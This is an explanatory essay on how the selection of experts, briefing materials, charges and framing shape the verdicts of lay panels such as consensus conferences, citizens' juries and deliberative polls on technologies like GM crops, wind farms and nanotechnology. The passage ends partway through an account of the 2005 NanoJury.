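# How Expert Selection and Briefing Materials Affect Lay Panels' Verdicts on New Technologies

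## Lay panels on new technologies and what they are told

A lay panel is a group of non-specialists who meet to learn about an issue, discuss it and report a judgment. Since the late 1980s, parliaments, research councils and museums have convened such panels on gene technology, food irradiation, electronic surveillance, nuclear waste and other technical subjects. The panels nearly always advise a public authority, which makes the decision. Members usually start with little knowledge of the subject and learn mostly from documents that others wrote and speakers that others invited. This raises the question of how far a panel's verdict, meaning its joint report or its members' measured opinions at the end, depends on what those people write and whom they invite.

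Britain's first national panel of this kind met in 1994 to consider plant biotechnology. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which funds research in the field, commissioned the Science Museum in London to run it, according to *Taking tomatoes seriously* (1994) by John Durant, the museum's assistant director. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* reports that over 400 people answered newspaper advertisements and 16 got places, including a road sweeper, an airline pilot, an A-level student and a retired engineer. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject, settled on seven questions, and put them to scientists, regulators, a seed company and Greenpeace before an audience at Regent's College. It then wrote an eight-page report without outside intervention, Times Higher Education reported at the time. The Open University's *Consensus conference on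 plant biotechnology* describes its influence on policy as negligible.

### How a consensus conference runs

The London organisers copied the consensus conference from Denmark. In this format, a lay panel sets questions for experts, hears them in public and writes a joint report. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces it to an American procedure of 1977 in which experts assessed medical technologies, but the Danish Board of Technology, a state-funded advisory body, gave lay people the central role. The board held its first consensus conference in 1987 and had held 22 by 2002.

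A manual from UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, sets out a timetable. Twenty-four weeks before the conference, the organiser assembles a planning group of five or six experts and stakeholders and contacts a journalist about the introductory material. A week later, the organiser writes to 2,000 randomly chosen citizens to ask who would like to take part. (The Danish board's description, which survives in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, mentions 1,000 letters and 14 places.) The organiser then selects from the volunteers a panel with as wide a mix as possible of age, gender, education, occupation and home region. The planning group comments on the journalist's draft, and the panel receives the finished text about three months before the conference.

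The panel then meets for two preparatory weekends. At the first, speakers introduce the subject, and the members brainstorm and sort their concerns into six to eight themes. They can ask for more information afterwards. At the second, they turn these concerns into the questions that will structure the conference and consider which experts they want to hear.

Accounts differ on how freely the panel chooses its experts. Hendriks says the panel selects presenters from a list of possible experts and interest group representatives, and Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, say that the management committee supplies the list. The Danish board says only that members "participate in choosing the experts". The UNU-CRIS manual gives the choice to the panel in its description of the experts' role, but its detailed timetable has the planning group make the final decisions two weeks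 after the second weekend. It also warns that the organiser's pool, which may include dozens of names, seldom satisfies the panel. The British panel had this problem. Watts (1994), in *Getting a taste of things to come*, reported that members received a list of 26 willing experts, soon wanted other names, and ended the weekend worried that they did not know whom to look to. The museum had difficulty finding enough experts to meet the panel's demands, according to Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (1994).

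Once the organiser has confirmed the experts, each receives the one or two questions that fall in their field and sends in a paper two weeks before the public event, which usually lasts three days. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answer the panel's questions in short presentations. On the second morning the panel cross-examines them, and the audience may join in. The panel then withdraws to write its report. According to Marris and Joly, it has about 24 hours to do so, much of it overnight. *UK Consensus Conference on Biotechnology* summarises an account by Geoffrey Lee, a bank operations manager who chaired the writing session in 1994, of a midnight deadline that slipped to half past five in the morning. On the last day the panel reads out its report, and the experts may correct only errors of fact.

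### Citizens' juries and deliberative polls

A citizens' jury is a panel of roughly 12 to 25 people that hears and questions witnesses over several days and answers a set question, called the charge. The main difference from the Danish format is that the jurors do not write the question. A sponsor, often a ministry or local authority, commissions and pays for the jury, and a separate organiser runs it. The organiser's staff draft the charge after consulting the sponsor and take it to an advisory committee of 6 to 15 knowledgeable people. With the committee's advice, they also set the agenda and choose the witnesses. In the UNU-CRIS timetable, all of this is final three weeks before the hearings open.

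Jurors can ask to recall a witness, and they may refuse or rewrite a charge question if they explain why in detail. Their questions should take up at least half of the time with witnesses, and the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that invented the method, requires its presenters to reserve ample time for them. At the end the jurors agree on recommendations or vote, and the sponsor has to act on the report or explain why it disagrees. The sponsor is not fully separate from the staff, though. In one of the two timetables that UNU-CRIS recommends, the sponsor reviews the draft charge, agenda and witness list in week nine and can ask for changes or end the project.

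A deliberative poll works on a larger scale and produces no joint report. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised it in 1988. The organisers survey a random sample, send the participants briefing materials (the documents, slides and films that inform them), and bring them together for a weekend. Small groups with trained moderators discuss the issue and prepare questions, which they put to competing experts and politicians in plenary sessions. Then everyone answers the original survey again. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling?* gives the typical sample size as about 200, though a 1996 event in the United States had 466 participants. It describes the resulting changes in opinion as representing the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed.

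The three formats give panel members different amounts of control. Involve's *Consensus Conference* lists the panel's say over subject matter and witnesses as a strength compared with the other two formats, and the division of labour supports this.

| Decision | Consensus conference | Citizens' jury | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Organiser or sponsor | Sponsor | Organiser and sponsor |
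| Questions to answer | Panel | Staff, after consulting sponsor and advisers | Organiser, as survey questions |
| Briefing materials | Organiser, with planning group; panel may ask for more | Staff, with advisers | Organiser |
| Expert witnesses | Panel, mostly from the organiser's list | Staff, with advisers | Organiser |
| Order and format of testimony | Panel and planning group | Staff, with advisers | Organiser; participants supply questions |
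| Verdict | Panel's report | Jurors' recommendations or vote | Participants' survey answers |

The planning group and the advisory committee are both oversight panels of outsiders, often with opposed interests, who check the materials, the witness list and how the event is run. Their power is uncertain, and because their role varies, ClimateXChange (2023) advises members and organisers to agree on the terms of reference case by case. In the Jefferson Center's juries, the committee is purely consultative (Barisione 2012, *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*), so it can object to a witness list but cannot veto it.

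### Where outsiders shape what a panel knows

Outsiders can shape what a panel knows through the charge, the options on offer, the briefing materials, the list of expert witnesses, and the order and format of their testimony.

The charge sets out which questions the panel is to decide. In a comparative review for the OECD, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report practitioners' advice that the charge should not lead participants toward an answer, should not be answerable with a plain yes or no, and should state the trade-offs. The options presented narrow the discussion further, since a panel that hears about three ways of regulating a technology may never discuss doing without it. Members receive briefing materials before they have any other source to compare them with. In 48% of the processes in the OECD review, organizers sent out reading before the first meeting.

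Witnesses are the most common source of information, with 79% of the processes inviting experts to speak and answer questions. Only 35% gave participants the right to request information and invite their own speakers. Staff may choose the witnesses or let opposing advocates choose them. They also decide the order of speakers, how long each one speaks, and whether witnesses appear alone or on a panel with rivals. Some influences are beyond anyone's control, such as a witness's affiliation and manner of speaking, which ClimateXChange notes can affect how members take the evidence. It expects discussion and good facilitation to help members see past these influences, which is reasonable and could be tested in an experiment.

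Organisers can use these points even within the format that gives a panel the most freedom. France held a conference on genetically modified crops in 1998, with a steering committee of four scientific advisers and three social scientists, none of them stakeholders. Marris and Joly describe how the committee wrote to the speakers for the preparatory weekends, listing the themes they should cover "even if they seem to you unimportant or complex". The panel's list of experts was to come from people the parliamentary office in charge had already interviewed for its own inquiry. Several environmental groups refused to take part. Still, the panel members surprised the organisers by interrupting their teachers and bringing them back to the points the panel cared about.

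### Frames and counterframes

The charge, options and documents also frame the issue for the panel. A frame is a way of describing an issue that settles what it is about and which considerations count. Suppose a town council proposes to close the street outside a primary school to cars every morning. One leaflet describes the plan as a matter of children's safety, and another describes it as a matter of whether residents can drive to their own front doors. Both give the same street, hours and traffic figures. If readers of the first leaflet back the closure more often than similar readers of the second, the difference is a framing effect, a change in opinion that comes from describing the same issue with a different emphasis.

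Someone who accepts that the plan is about safety can still oppose it with a counterargument, for example that the cars will only make the next street more dangerous. The leaflet about front doors is a counterframe, a rival account of what the issue is about. Barisione uses this distinction to explain how a carefully balanced event can still be biased. If an organiser finds one speaker for and one against on every point but keeps them all on the subject of safety, the members will weigh accidents on one street against accidents on the next and hardly think about access. Barisione argues that a frame also tends to bring along a cause, a culprit and a remedy, which in the street example would be traffic, careless drivers and a barrier.

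Barisione proposes protecting participants from framing by showing them real counterframes and letting them redefine the issue as they go. The article is theoretical, so this is a hypothesis about panels, and it does not measure how much frames influence them. On this view, a consensus conference seems better protected than a jury because its members write the questions, but they do so after reading the organiser's introduction.

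### What would prove that a verdict depends on these inputs

To show that an input affects verdicts, a researcher needs a comparison in which only that input differs. The researcher randomly assigns people from one population to two or more conditions, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. To test the effect of the witness list, for example, the researcher varies the list but has every group judge the same technology, with the same charge, documents, time and style of facilitation. The verdicts are all measured the same way.

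Each condition also needs several panels, which is expensive. Panel members talk to each other, so one forceful juror or gifted facilitator can sway the whole group. With only one panel per condition, researchers cannot separate that person's influence from the effect of the witness list. If each panel has *m* members whose final opinions correlate at *ρ* (0 if they are no more alike than people in different panels, 1 if they all agree), the variance of the average opinion is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for the same number of independent people. For panels of 12 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so 120 people in ten panels provide about as much information as 57 independent people. When a panel issues a joint report, *ρ* is in effect 1, and the panel counts as one observation whatever its size.

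Studies that divide their groups by more than one factor can quickly have too few left to compare. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012), in *Framing for Democracy*, held eight forums with 76 students to compare two versions of an issue guide, one built for debate between opposed sides and one that set out choices for joint deliberation. Four forums used each guide, but the design also split the students by their experience of deliberation, which left only one forum per guide at the moderate and deep levels. At either level, a difference between the two forums could come from the guide or from the nine or ten people who happened to be in each forum.

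A before-and-after change in a single panel is even weaker evidence of a briefing's effect. In a 2011 deliberative poll on Korean unification, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, by Stanford University's figures. That rise combines any effects of the documents, the particular experts, the small-group discussions, news in the meantime, and answering the same questionnaire twice. A comparison group that answered both surveys but did not attend would account for the last two. It would not show what the same participants would have concluded from a different briefing, which is needed to judge the organisers' influence. A lack of change does not rule out that influence either, because a one-sided briefing can also keep in place opinions that would otherwise have changed.

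One member of the 1994 panel illustrates the difficulty. Deanna Brostoff, a caterer, told Watts during the second weekend that she would have said she was against plant biotechnology before, "But now I can see the benefits." Another member remarked that the group had so far met nobody fiercely opposed to it, though Lee recalled an environmentalist among the first weekend's speakers. Brostoff may have learned something that any fair introduction would have taught her, or a different set of speakers might have left her view unchanged. Nobody can tell which, because there was no second panel with other speakers.

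Comparing panels from different countries does not isolate the effect of expert selection and briefing. Marris and Joly counted ten consensus conferences outside Denmark on genetically modified food and farming by the end of 1999, but the members, organisers, expert lists and state of the public dispute all changed together from one to the next. The reports are also hard to score, since panels typically set conditions for a technology instead of giving a plain yes or no.

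The German planning cell, a four-day panel of about 25 people, comes closer to an experiment because, unlike a consensus conference, it is repeated many times. Hendriks describes a Bavarian project on consumer protection that ran 18 cells with 425 participants in five places in 2001 and 2002. For consistency, the conveners gave every cell the same programme of 16 units, so the project could show how much verdicts vary between cells but not how a different programme would have affected them. Conveners usually run two cells an hour apart at the same venue, so they could have tested the effect of speaker selection by giving one cell in each pair a different list of speakers.

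## How much opinions move with information and how much with discussion

Organisers control most of what panel members read and hear, but much less of what members tell each other. If opinions move mainly while members read and listen, whoever supplies the material has a large influence on the verdict. The mix of members matters more if opinions move mainly in discussion.

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of information and discussion in two ways. Some survey a panel when the evidence ends and again after the members have discussed it. Others send the documents to people who never meet and compare their opinions with those of people who do. Researchers using the first method mostly conclude that information changed opinions, while those using the second mostly conclude that the meeting did.

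### Surveys taken between the evidence and the discussion

An early study of this kind concerned the Bloomfield Track, a rough four-wheel-drive route through rainforest in north-eastern Australia that environmentalists and local supporters of the road had fought over since the 1980s. In January 2000, researchers from the Australian National University asked a citizens' jury of 12 people from the region to recommend how to manage it. Over four days, the jurors visited the site, heard two days of witnesses on subjects such as engineering, the reef, tourism and local communities, and spent the final day discussing the evidence and writing their report (Niemeyer and Blamey 2005, *Deliberation in the Wilderness*). They ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it, at the start, at the end of the third day and at the close.

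At the start, seven of the 12 jurors ranked closure last and two ranked it first. At the end, seven ranked it first. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) used the middle survey to show that attitudes had moved more during the information phase than during the formal discussion on the last day. They attribute this to "deliberation within", in which people weigh arguments in their own heads, and do so harder when they know they will soon have to defend a position to others.

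One objection is that the information phase came first and lasted three times as long as the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer reply that the changes were not proportional to the time spent and were not all in one direction. The study had only one jury of 12 and no comparison group. The information phase also included discussion. According to the published timetable, the jurors had four hours of sessions among themselves before the middle survey, and up to 20 minutes after each presentation to discuss it and prepare questions. Some of the change that Goodin and Niemeyer credit to information may have come from those conversations.

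Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, repeated the exercise with three juries, 47 people in all, on onshore wind farms in Scotland between October 2013 and February 2014. They chose towns with different experience of wind farms. Coldstream had none nearby and none planned, Helensburgh had one under consideration, and Aberfeldy had a large one within 10 kilometres. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, to agree on principles for deciding about wind farm development.

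On the first Saturday the jurors heard five witnesses, and a board that included supporters and opponents of wind farms oversaw the session. An academic gave an overview of energy and climate change that was meant to be impartial. Two witnesses then argued for and against wind power, and another two for and against onshore wind farms. The talks were short, and the jurors spent longer on questions, which they first chose in small groups. Between the two Saturdays they had a handbook to consult and received written answers to the questions the witnesses had not had time for. On the second Saturday they chose their own themes, discussed them and wrote a list of principles in order of priority. The information and discussion phases lasted equally long, so one objection to the Australian study does not apply here.

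Thompson and colleagues surveyed the jurors four times, at the start and end of each Saturday, to separate the effects of the evidence, the weeks at home and the discussion. They added up each juror's answers to six statements about wind power and energy policy into a score from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive). The average scores were as follows.

| Jury | Start | After the witnesses | After the break | After the discussion |
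|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (15 people) | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (14) | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy (18) | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| All jurors (47) | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |

The day with the witnesses accounts for 79% of the overall fall. It also accounts for 87% of the fall in the score about wind farms in the juror's own area and 76% of the fall in the score about planning. The average hardly moved during the break, although 88% of the jurors looked for more information then, from the handbook, the witnesses' written answers, friends, family or the internet.

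The same programme had very different effects in the three towns. Helensburgh's score fell by seven points on the first Saturday and Aberfeldy's by about one, which could be chance. The Helensburgh jury was unbalanced from the start. Ten of its 14 members were men, and most of the recruits who failed to turn up had expressed moderate support for wind energy. The one juror who favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". Thompson and colleagues think the prospect of a local wind farm also played a part, but with one jury per town they cannot separate the effect of the town from that of the people who happened to come. When they analysed all the jurors as one sample and allowed for similarities between jurors from the same town, the fall after the witnesses was no longer significant at the 5% level on any of the three scores. The study also had no comparison group that skipped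 the witnesses.

All three juries moved against wind power on the first Saturday, even though the organisers had paired every supporter with an opponent. Thompson and colleagues suggest that most jurors arrived mildly in favour and found the issue more complicated than they had thought. If so, a balanced programme can still move opinions in one direction, depending on the views jurors start with.

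South Korea's national health insurer ran a similar sequence in a single day. Lee's *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* (2026) reviews two of its workshops, each with 30 volunteers who answered surveys before a two-hour information session, after it, and after a two-hour debate. One workshop considered whether families should pay part of the cost of children's hospital stays. At the start, about half the participants opposed any charge and a third were unsure, leaving roughly a sixth in favour. After talks by a health economist, a paediatric specialist and a campaigner against charges, about half were in favour and half against. After the debate, over 60% were in favour and a quarter against. The talks seem to have helped undecided participants make up their minds, while opposition fell only after the debate.

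The other workshop asked whether the insurer should cover traditional herbal medicine. The only speaker had a doctorate in traditional medicine, and support for coverage stayed at about 55% throughout. But participants moved toward charging patients a larger share of the cost than for conventional drugs. Lee could not track individuals across the surveys and found no record of what the experts told the participants, so the workshops give only a rough picture.

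### People who got the documents but not the meeting

*Does talking matter?* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2020) compares participants in We the Citizens, a 2011 pilot for a national citizens' assembly in Ireland, with people who received only the written information. The figures here come from the 2012 conference version, *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*. The pilot brought 100 people together for a weekend. Experts wrote short papers setting out both sides of each topic, and the organisers sent them to the participants in advance. The organisers also sent the papers on one topic, how Ireland should close its budget deficit, to a second group who had shown interest in the weekend but could not come, and interviewed 101 of them afterwards. A third group of about 400 received nothing. All three groups answered telephone surveys before and after.

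Opinions changed a lot among those who attended the weekend and barely at all among those who only read. Opposition to selling state assets rose from 49% to 91% in the weekend group, but fell from 53% to 49% among the readers and from 50% to 46% in the group that received nothing. Support for water charges rose from 62% to almost 85% in the weekend group and did not change among the readers. Opposition to a property tax fell from 58% to 40% in the weekend group and did not change significantly in the others. O'Malley and colleagues conclude that discussion, not information, causes most of the opinion change that other researchers have seen in such events.

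The design does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers did not assign people to groups at random, and those who attended were more interested in politics to begin with. Nobody checked whether the 101 readers read the papers, and the sample was too small to detect a shift of a few points. The researchers also measured how far individuals had moved in either direction, since opposite moves cancel out in an average. By that measure, the weekend group changed more than the readers on seven of eight questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of student fees. The two expert advocates agreed with each other on both of those subjects.

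The advocates opened the session on the deficit with short talks in person, and the experts stayed on hand while participants talked at their tables. The weekend group therefore had both discussion and live experts, while the readers had neither. The large shift on state assets could come from eight people around a table persuading each other, or from hearing two experts who did not disagree.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that avoids the problem of participants choosing whether to attend. It was part of a 2002 deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, on the level of service at the local airport and on whether towns should share the property tax from new commercial developments. Of 1,032 people interviewed, 133 took part, according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United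 States*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials. All participants received balanced briefing materials on both issues. The organisers then randomly chose which small groups would discuss the airport first and which would discuss revenue sharing first, and surveyed everyone after the first session.

At that point, the people who had started with the airport had received the materials on revenue sharing and chatted with other participants, but had not yet had their session on it. Their views on revenue sharing had not changed, while the views of those who had just spent a session on it had shifted sharply. Because the order was random, the difference must come from the session or from chance variation among the 133 people. The session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts and advocates, so the experiment separates the effect of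 reading from that of attending, but can't show how much of the shift came from the experts and how much from the discussion. It also covered only two topics in one city.

Carman and colleagues ran a larger randomised trial in the United States, reported in *Effectiveness of Public Deliberation Methods for Gathering Input Healthcare* (2015). They assigned people either to one of four deliberative methods, which differed in length and in how participants interacted, or to a group that received only reading materials. The trial included 1,338 people and 76 deliberating groups, according to *Study Finds 'Public Deliberation' Effectively Captures Informed Views*, published by AIR, the research institute that ran it. All participants considered whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should set limits. Each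 of the four methods differed significantly from reading alone on at least one measure of knowledge or attitude. This is a modest result, because each method was tested on several measures, but it suggests that meeting adds something to reading, at least on a question about values.

Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, came closest to holding the information constant. With the help of two US senators, they recruited several hundred constituents in 2017 to consider immigration reform and randomly assigned them to three conditions. Some joined an online group discussion built around an issue guide and short videos. Others watched the same videos alone and worked through a questionnaire that made them face the same trade-offs. The rest could watch the videos or skip them. Thinking the issue through alone had a larger effect than access to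 the videos, and group discussion had nearly twice the effect of thinking alone. The effect is an average over dozens of survey items on satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and whether people felt they had changed their minds, so it is weak evidence of which policy people ended up favouring.

The University of Turku's *Citizens' Jury Statement Increased Readers' Knowledge of the Issue* describes a test of the statement written by a citizens' jury on forests in Lapland. People outside the jury who read the full statement knew more afterwards, but their attitudes did not change.

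### Why the results conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears when the parts of each event are compared, because researchers have differed on which parts count as information and which as discussion.

| Study | Counted as information | Counted as discussion | Where the larger effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodin and Niemeyer | Site visit, testimony, questions to witnesses, some jury sessions | Last day of talk and report writing | Information |
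| Thompson and colleagues | Testimony and questions to witnesses | Second Saturday | Information |
| O'Malley and colleagues | Expert papers read at home | Weekend with expert talks and table discussion | Discussion |
| Farrar and colleagues | Briefing materials and casual talk | Small groups and questions to experts | Discussion |
| Minozzi and colleagues | Videos | Online group discussion | Discussion |

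In the first four studies, the larger effect came from whichever category, information or discussion, included the live experts. The Australian and Scottish researchers counted the questioning of experts as information, while the Irish and New Haven researchers counted it as part of the meeting. All four results fit the explanation that people change their minds when they hear and question experts in person, and that documents alone may move them little. If so, organisers could influence opinions more through their choice of experts than through the briefing book.

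Two findings do not fit this pattern. Minozzi and colleagues found a benefit from discussion without live experts, but they mostly measured outcomes other than policy opinions. In a Danish deliberative poll on joining the euro, which O'Malley and colleagues cite, opinions moved more in the three weeks when participants received the briefing materials than over the deliberation weekend. That poll had no comparison group, so public debate about the euro could have caused the early movement. None of these researchers ran a direct test, in which one group would question the experts and go home while another questioned the same experts and then discussed what they had heard.

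The timing of the surveys can also exaggerate the effect of information when it comes first. Suppose opinions drift toward a settled position, and each of two equally powerful phases closes three-quarters of the remaining distance. The first phase moves opinions 75% of the way and the second about 19%, so the first produces 80% of the change. The Scottish figures look much like this. Thompson and colleagues answer that Canadian citizens' assemblies held discussions both before and after hearing the information, and the information still influenced members' attitudes most. This weakens the objection, but the assemblies did not randomise the order, as the New Haven organisers did.

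People who expect to argue about a document probably read it more closely. The Australian and Scottish jurors knew they would have a discussion, while the Irish readers at home knew only that someone would telephone. Results from home readers may therefore understate how much the same papers affect a panel member, because part of the effect of discussion comes beforehand, through closer reading. Minozzi and colleagues found that prompting people to think had more effect than access to the videos, which supports this.

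Topic salience, meaning how much people have already heard and thought about an issue, explains some differences in how far opinions move. In the year before the New Haven poll, the region's most popular newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. The airport session changed opinions less than the revenue-sharing session, presumably because participants already knew the arguments. The Aberfeldy jurors, who lived near a working wind farm, changed their overall view of wind power less than the Helensburgh jurors, many of whom did not know about the proposals for their own area. Opinions may therefore move more on panels about technologies that have barely reached the news. But salience does not explain why home readers in Ireland kept their opinions while those who attended moved by up to 42 points, since both groups had lived through the same economic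 crisis.

How much people learn is a poor guide to whether they change their minds. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compared 348 people who attended a three-day deliberative poll near Brussels with 729 who did not. Attendees became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change. Sanders tested whether the change followed from knowledge gained, the quality of the small-group discussions, pressure to conform, the influence of the experts and politicians, or the kind of person who agrees to attend. None of these consistently gave a satisfactory explanation.

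### From an effect of information to an effect of its selection

Even a clear finding that information moves opinions more than discussion does would not measure the organisers' influence, and neither does a before-and-after change in a single panel. Let *V*(0) be the share of a panel that would approve a project with no briefing, *V*(A) the share after the briefing the organisers chose, and *V*(B) the share after another briefing they could reasonably have chosen. Most of the studies above try to estimate *V*(A) − *V*(0), but the organisers' influence through their choice of material is *V*(A) − *V*(B).

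The effect of briefing a panel can differ widely from the effect of choosing different experts for the briefing. Suppose 40% of panelists would approve a wind farm without a briefing and 60% do after briefing A. If briefing B, with other experts, also leads to 60%, the information has moved opinion by 20 points and the choice of experts has not moved it. If briefing B leads to 30%, the choice of experts has moved it by 30 points. A researcher who uses only briefing A sees a 20-point rise in both cases.

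The Scottish organisers came close to such a comparison by accident when they had to replace two of the five witnesses in Coldstream. Thompson and colleagues judged that this made little difference. But Coldstream also had different jurors and a different local situation, so its result cannot show what effect the original witnesses would have had there.

On the first day of the Australian jury, a bus was due to take the jurors to the Bloomfield River and the isolated communities beyond it, which depended on the road. It ran late and turned back 10 kilometres short, and the jurors got out on a steep, newly concreted stretch in the rainforest. Niemeyer and Blamey regard this stop as a turning point for at least some jurors, and they think a visit to the communities could have swayed jurors as much towards keeping the road. Two community groups had also refused to give evidence. The final count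 was seven for closure and five for keeping the road open, so two jurors changing sides would have reversed the result. Niemeyer and Blamey conclude that authorities should use a jury's reasons more than its count of preferences, since the reasons show which facts the verdict depended on.

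## The question, the options and the futures described

The Australian jurors ranked five options for the Bloomfield Track, but they did not draw up the list. Somebody sets a jury's charge and options before any witness speaks, so even a carefully balanced programme of evidence is balanced only in relation to those choices.

### What a charge leaves out

In 1991 and 1992, participants in a German technology assessment disputed the question it should address. The assessment covered crops genetically modified to survive weedkiller. The Berlin Science Centre ran it, and a government ministry that was promoting biotechnology paid for it. The 50 or so participants came from regulators, farming associations, consumer organisations and environmental groups rather than the general public, and they included open supporters and opponents of the crops. According to *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*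 (Levidow, 2007), a critical review of such exercises, the organisers asked what consequences the crops might have. The environmental groups wanted to start from the farmers' problem, weeds, and compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused.

The organisers' question also put the burden of proof on opponents, who had to produce evidence of a risk because the state otherwise had no ground for a ban. Supporters did not have to show a benefit. The organisers compared the new crops with intensive farming, so they treated any risk shared with ordinary crops and spraying as normal. The environmental groups left before the end, complaining among other things about the time it took to comment on long expert reports. Van den Daele, the coordinator, later said that their real quarrel was over who decides how society develops, not over special risks. He may have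 been right, but the organisers' question left no room for that quarrel. One argument for the narrow question is that the state could restrict a crop mainly on grounds of risk, so regulators might have had little use for advice on the best way to weed a field.

Leaving out an option can change a verdict even when the jurors' opinions stay the same and are reported accurately. Suppose 15 jurors are considering weed control. Eight would most like farmers to rotate their crops and weed by machine, but prefer a new crop to present spraying. Four want the new crop, and three want to keep spraying as now. If the charge asks whether the new crop should replace present practice, the new crop wins by 12 votes to 3. If it asks how farmers should control weeds, machine weeding wins with eight votes, against four for the new crop and three for spraying.

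A longer list of options may also change the verdicts of real panels. In a doctoral thesis on geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), Bellamy had specialists and citizens' panels appraise geoengineering proposals alongside ways of cutting emissions. The ways of cutting emissions usually did better, and injecting particles into the stratosphere ranked particularly poorly. Bellamy calls this radically different from the picture in other appraisals. He also used a wider range of criteria and perspectives than those appraisals did, so the longer list of options may not explain the whole difference.

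Organisers sometimes have to defend the limits of the subject during the event. In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a series of public meetings on genetically modified (GM) crops. Some participants compared official claims about the crops with official claims about Iraq's weapons, suspecting the government of distorting both. Levidow reports that the chair tried to bring them back to the crops, but they kept making the comparison. They saw the question of whether to trust the government's information as part of the subject.

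### How a frame leads to a remedy

Barisione explains how a description can steer a panel even when no option is missing. In primary framing, the organisers first define the issue, place it in a familiar category, stress some sides of it and link it to ideas the members already hold. In secondary framing, the members then draw conclusions from that definition about the cause of the problem, who is to blame and how to fix it.

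A jury on new crops might meet under the title "Feeding a growing population". The problem is then a shortage of food, the cause is low yields, and the obvious remedy is a crop that yields more. If the title were "Why farmers cannot sell what they grow", the jury would look for the cause in prices and markets, and might hardly discuss yields.

Barisione stresses that a frame can decide an outcome even if the procedure has no visible flaw, the members do not notice the frame and nobody intended it. He calls it manipulation when the organisers do intend it, but he does not think an unintended frame is necessarily less worrying, since some frames go unnoticed precisely because they seem too obvious to question. He proposes looking for frames by examining who promotes and sponsors the event, where it takes place and who speaks. The next step is to read the title, opening statements and final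 questions of the written material, and to look at which facts, proposals and arguments the organisers included.

Barisione applies his method to Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels for two days in 2007. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% to 42%, the largest shift on any of the dozens of opinion questions. Barisione suggests that participants may have heard good arguments and concluded that a later retirement age was in everyone's interest, or that the event's European institutional setting and its selection of options may have presented pensions as a problem that needed this kind of solution. He says only a purpose-built experiment could distinguish between these explanations. His method can show only whether the conditions for a fair argument were in place.

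### Plant biotechnology in London

Members of Britain's 1994 consensus conference had more freedom than those in the German exercise because they wrote their own seven questions, but the organisers chose the subject. Levidow reports that the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council was at first reluctant to pay for a conference, and agreed because the organisers proposed to focus on crops, which it saw as the "least contentious" area of biotechnology and safer than work on animals. Civil servants objected that crops were not then a matter of policy debate. The panel therefore examined a technology on which Parliament had no decision to make.

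The critics' main complaint is that the process narrowed the members' own concerns. Joss and Durant, two of the organisers, recorded that members asked one another who was "in control" of the technology, who set research priorities, who would monitor the environment and who was accountable. Levidow argues that the panel's report reduced these questions to recommendations on safety controls and patents. Purdue, a critic whom Levidow quotes, blames the division of labour in which lay people ask and experts answer. In Purdue's view, it encouraged members to act as if they knew less than they did and to defer to experts even outside the experts' own fields. The organisers also told the panel to write a single report with no minority views, so the report left out some of the more critical opinions. Wallace, in *The issue of framing and consensus conferences*, warns more generally that the format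 has limits as a way for citizens to deliberate.

The organisers presented themselves as neutral go-betweens and read the report as "qualified support" for plant biotechnology. The Genetics Forum, a campaign group, reprinted parts of the same report under the title *Whose consensus?* to show how far it departed from government policy. The text supports both readings. The members described British regulation as among the most stringent, but they also opposed any extension of patent rights, contrary to government policy, and asked for compulsory labelling of GM food.

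Levidow's argument that the organisers' framework narrowed the verdict is plausible but hard to confirm. He attended only the public conclusion and otherwise relies on other people's accounts, several of them critical. The panel wrote through the night and had to agree on every sentence, which could have kept the question of control out of the verdict under any framework. The format does allow panels to raise that question, since a Danish consensus conference in 1999 asked for measures to stop GM products "becoming controlled by monopolistic companies". But Danish environmental groups had by then been raising such issues in public for more than a decade, sometimes with state money, whereas Britain had had little public debate about GM crops when the London panel met.

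### A jury that first chose its own subject

The NanoJury of 2005 gives a rare view of what panel members would discuss if nobody set the subject. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, had become a test case in Britain for consulting the public early. According to Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday (2007), in *Democratic technologies?*, the hope was that big decisions on funding and regulation might still be open. Greenpeace UK and Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre came up with the idea of a jury. PEALS, a research centre at Newcastle University, ran it in Calderdale, West Yorkshire, with 25 people recruited partly at random from the electoral roll and partly through community organisations.

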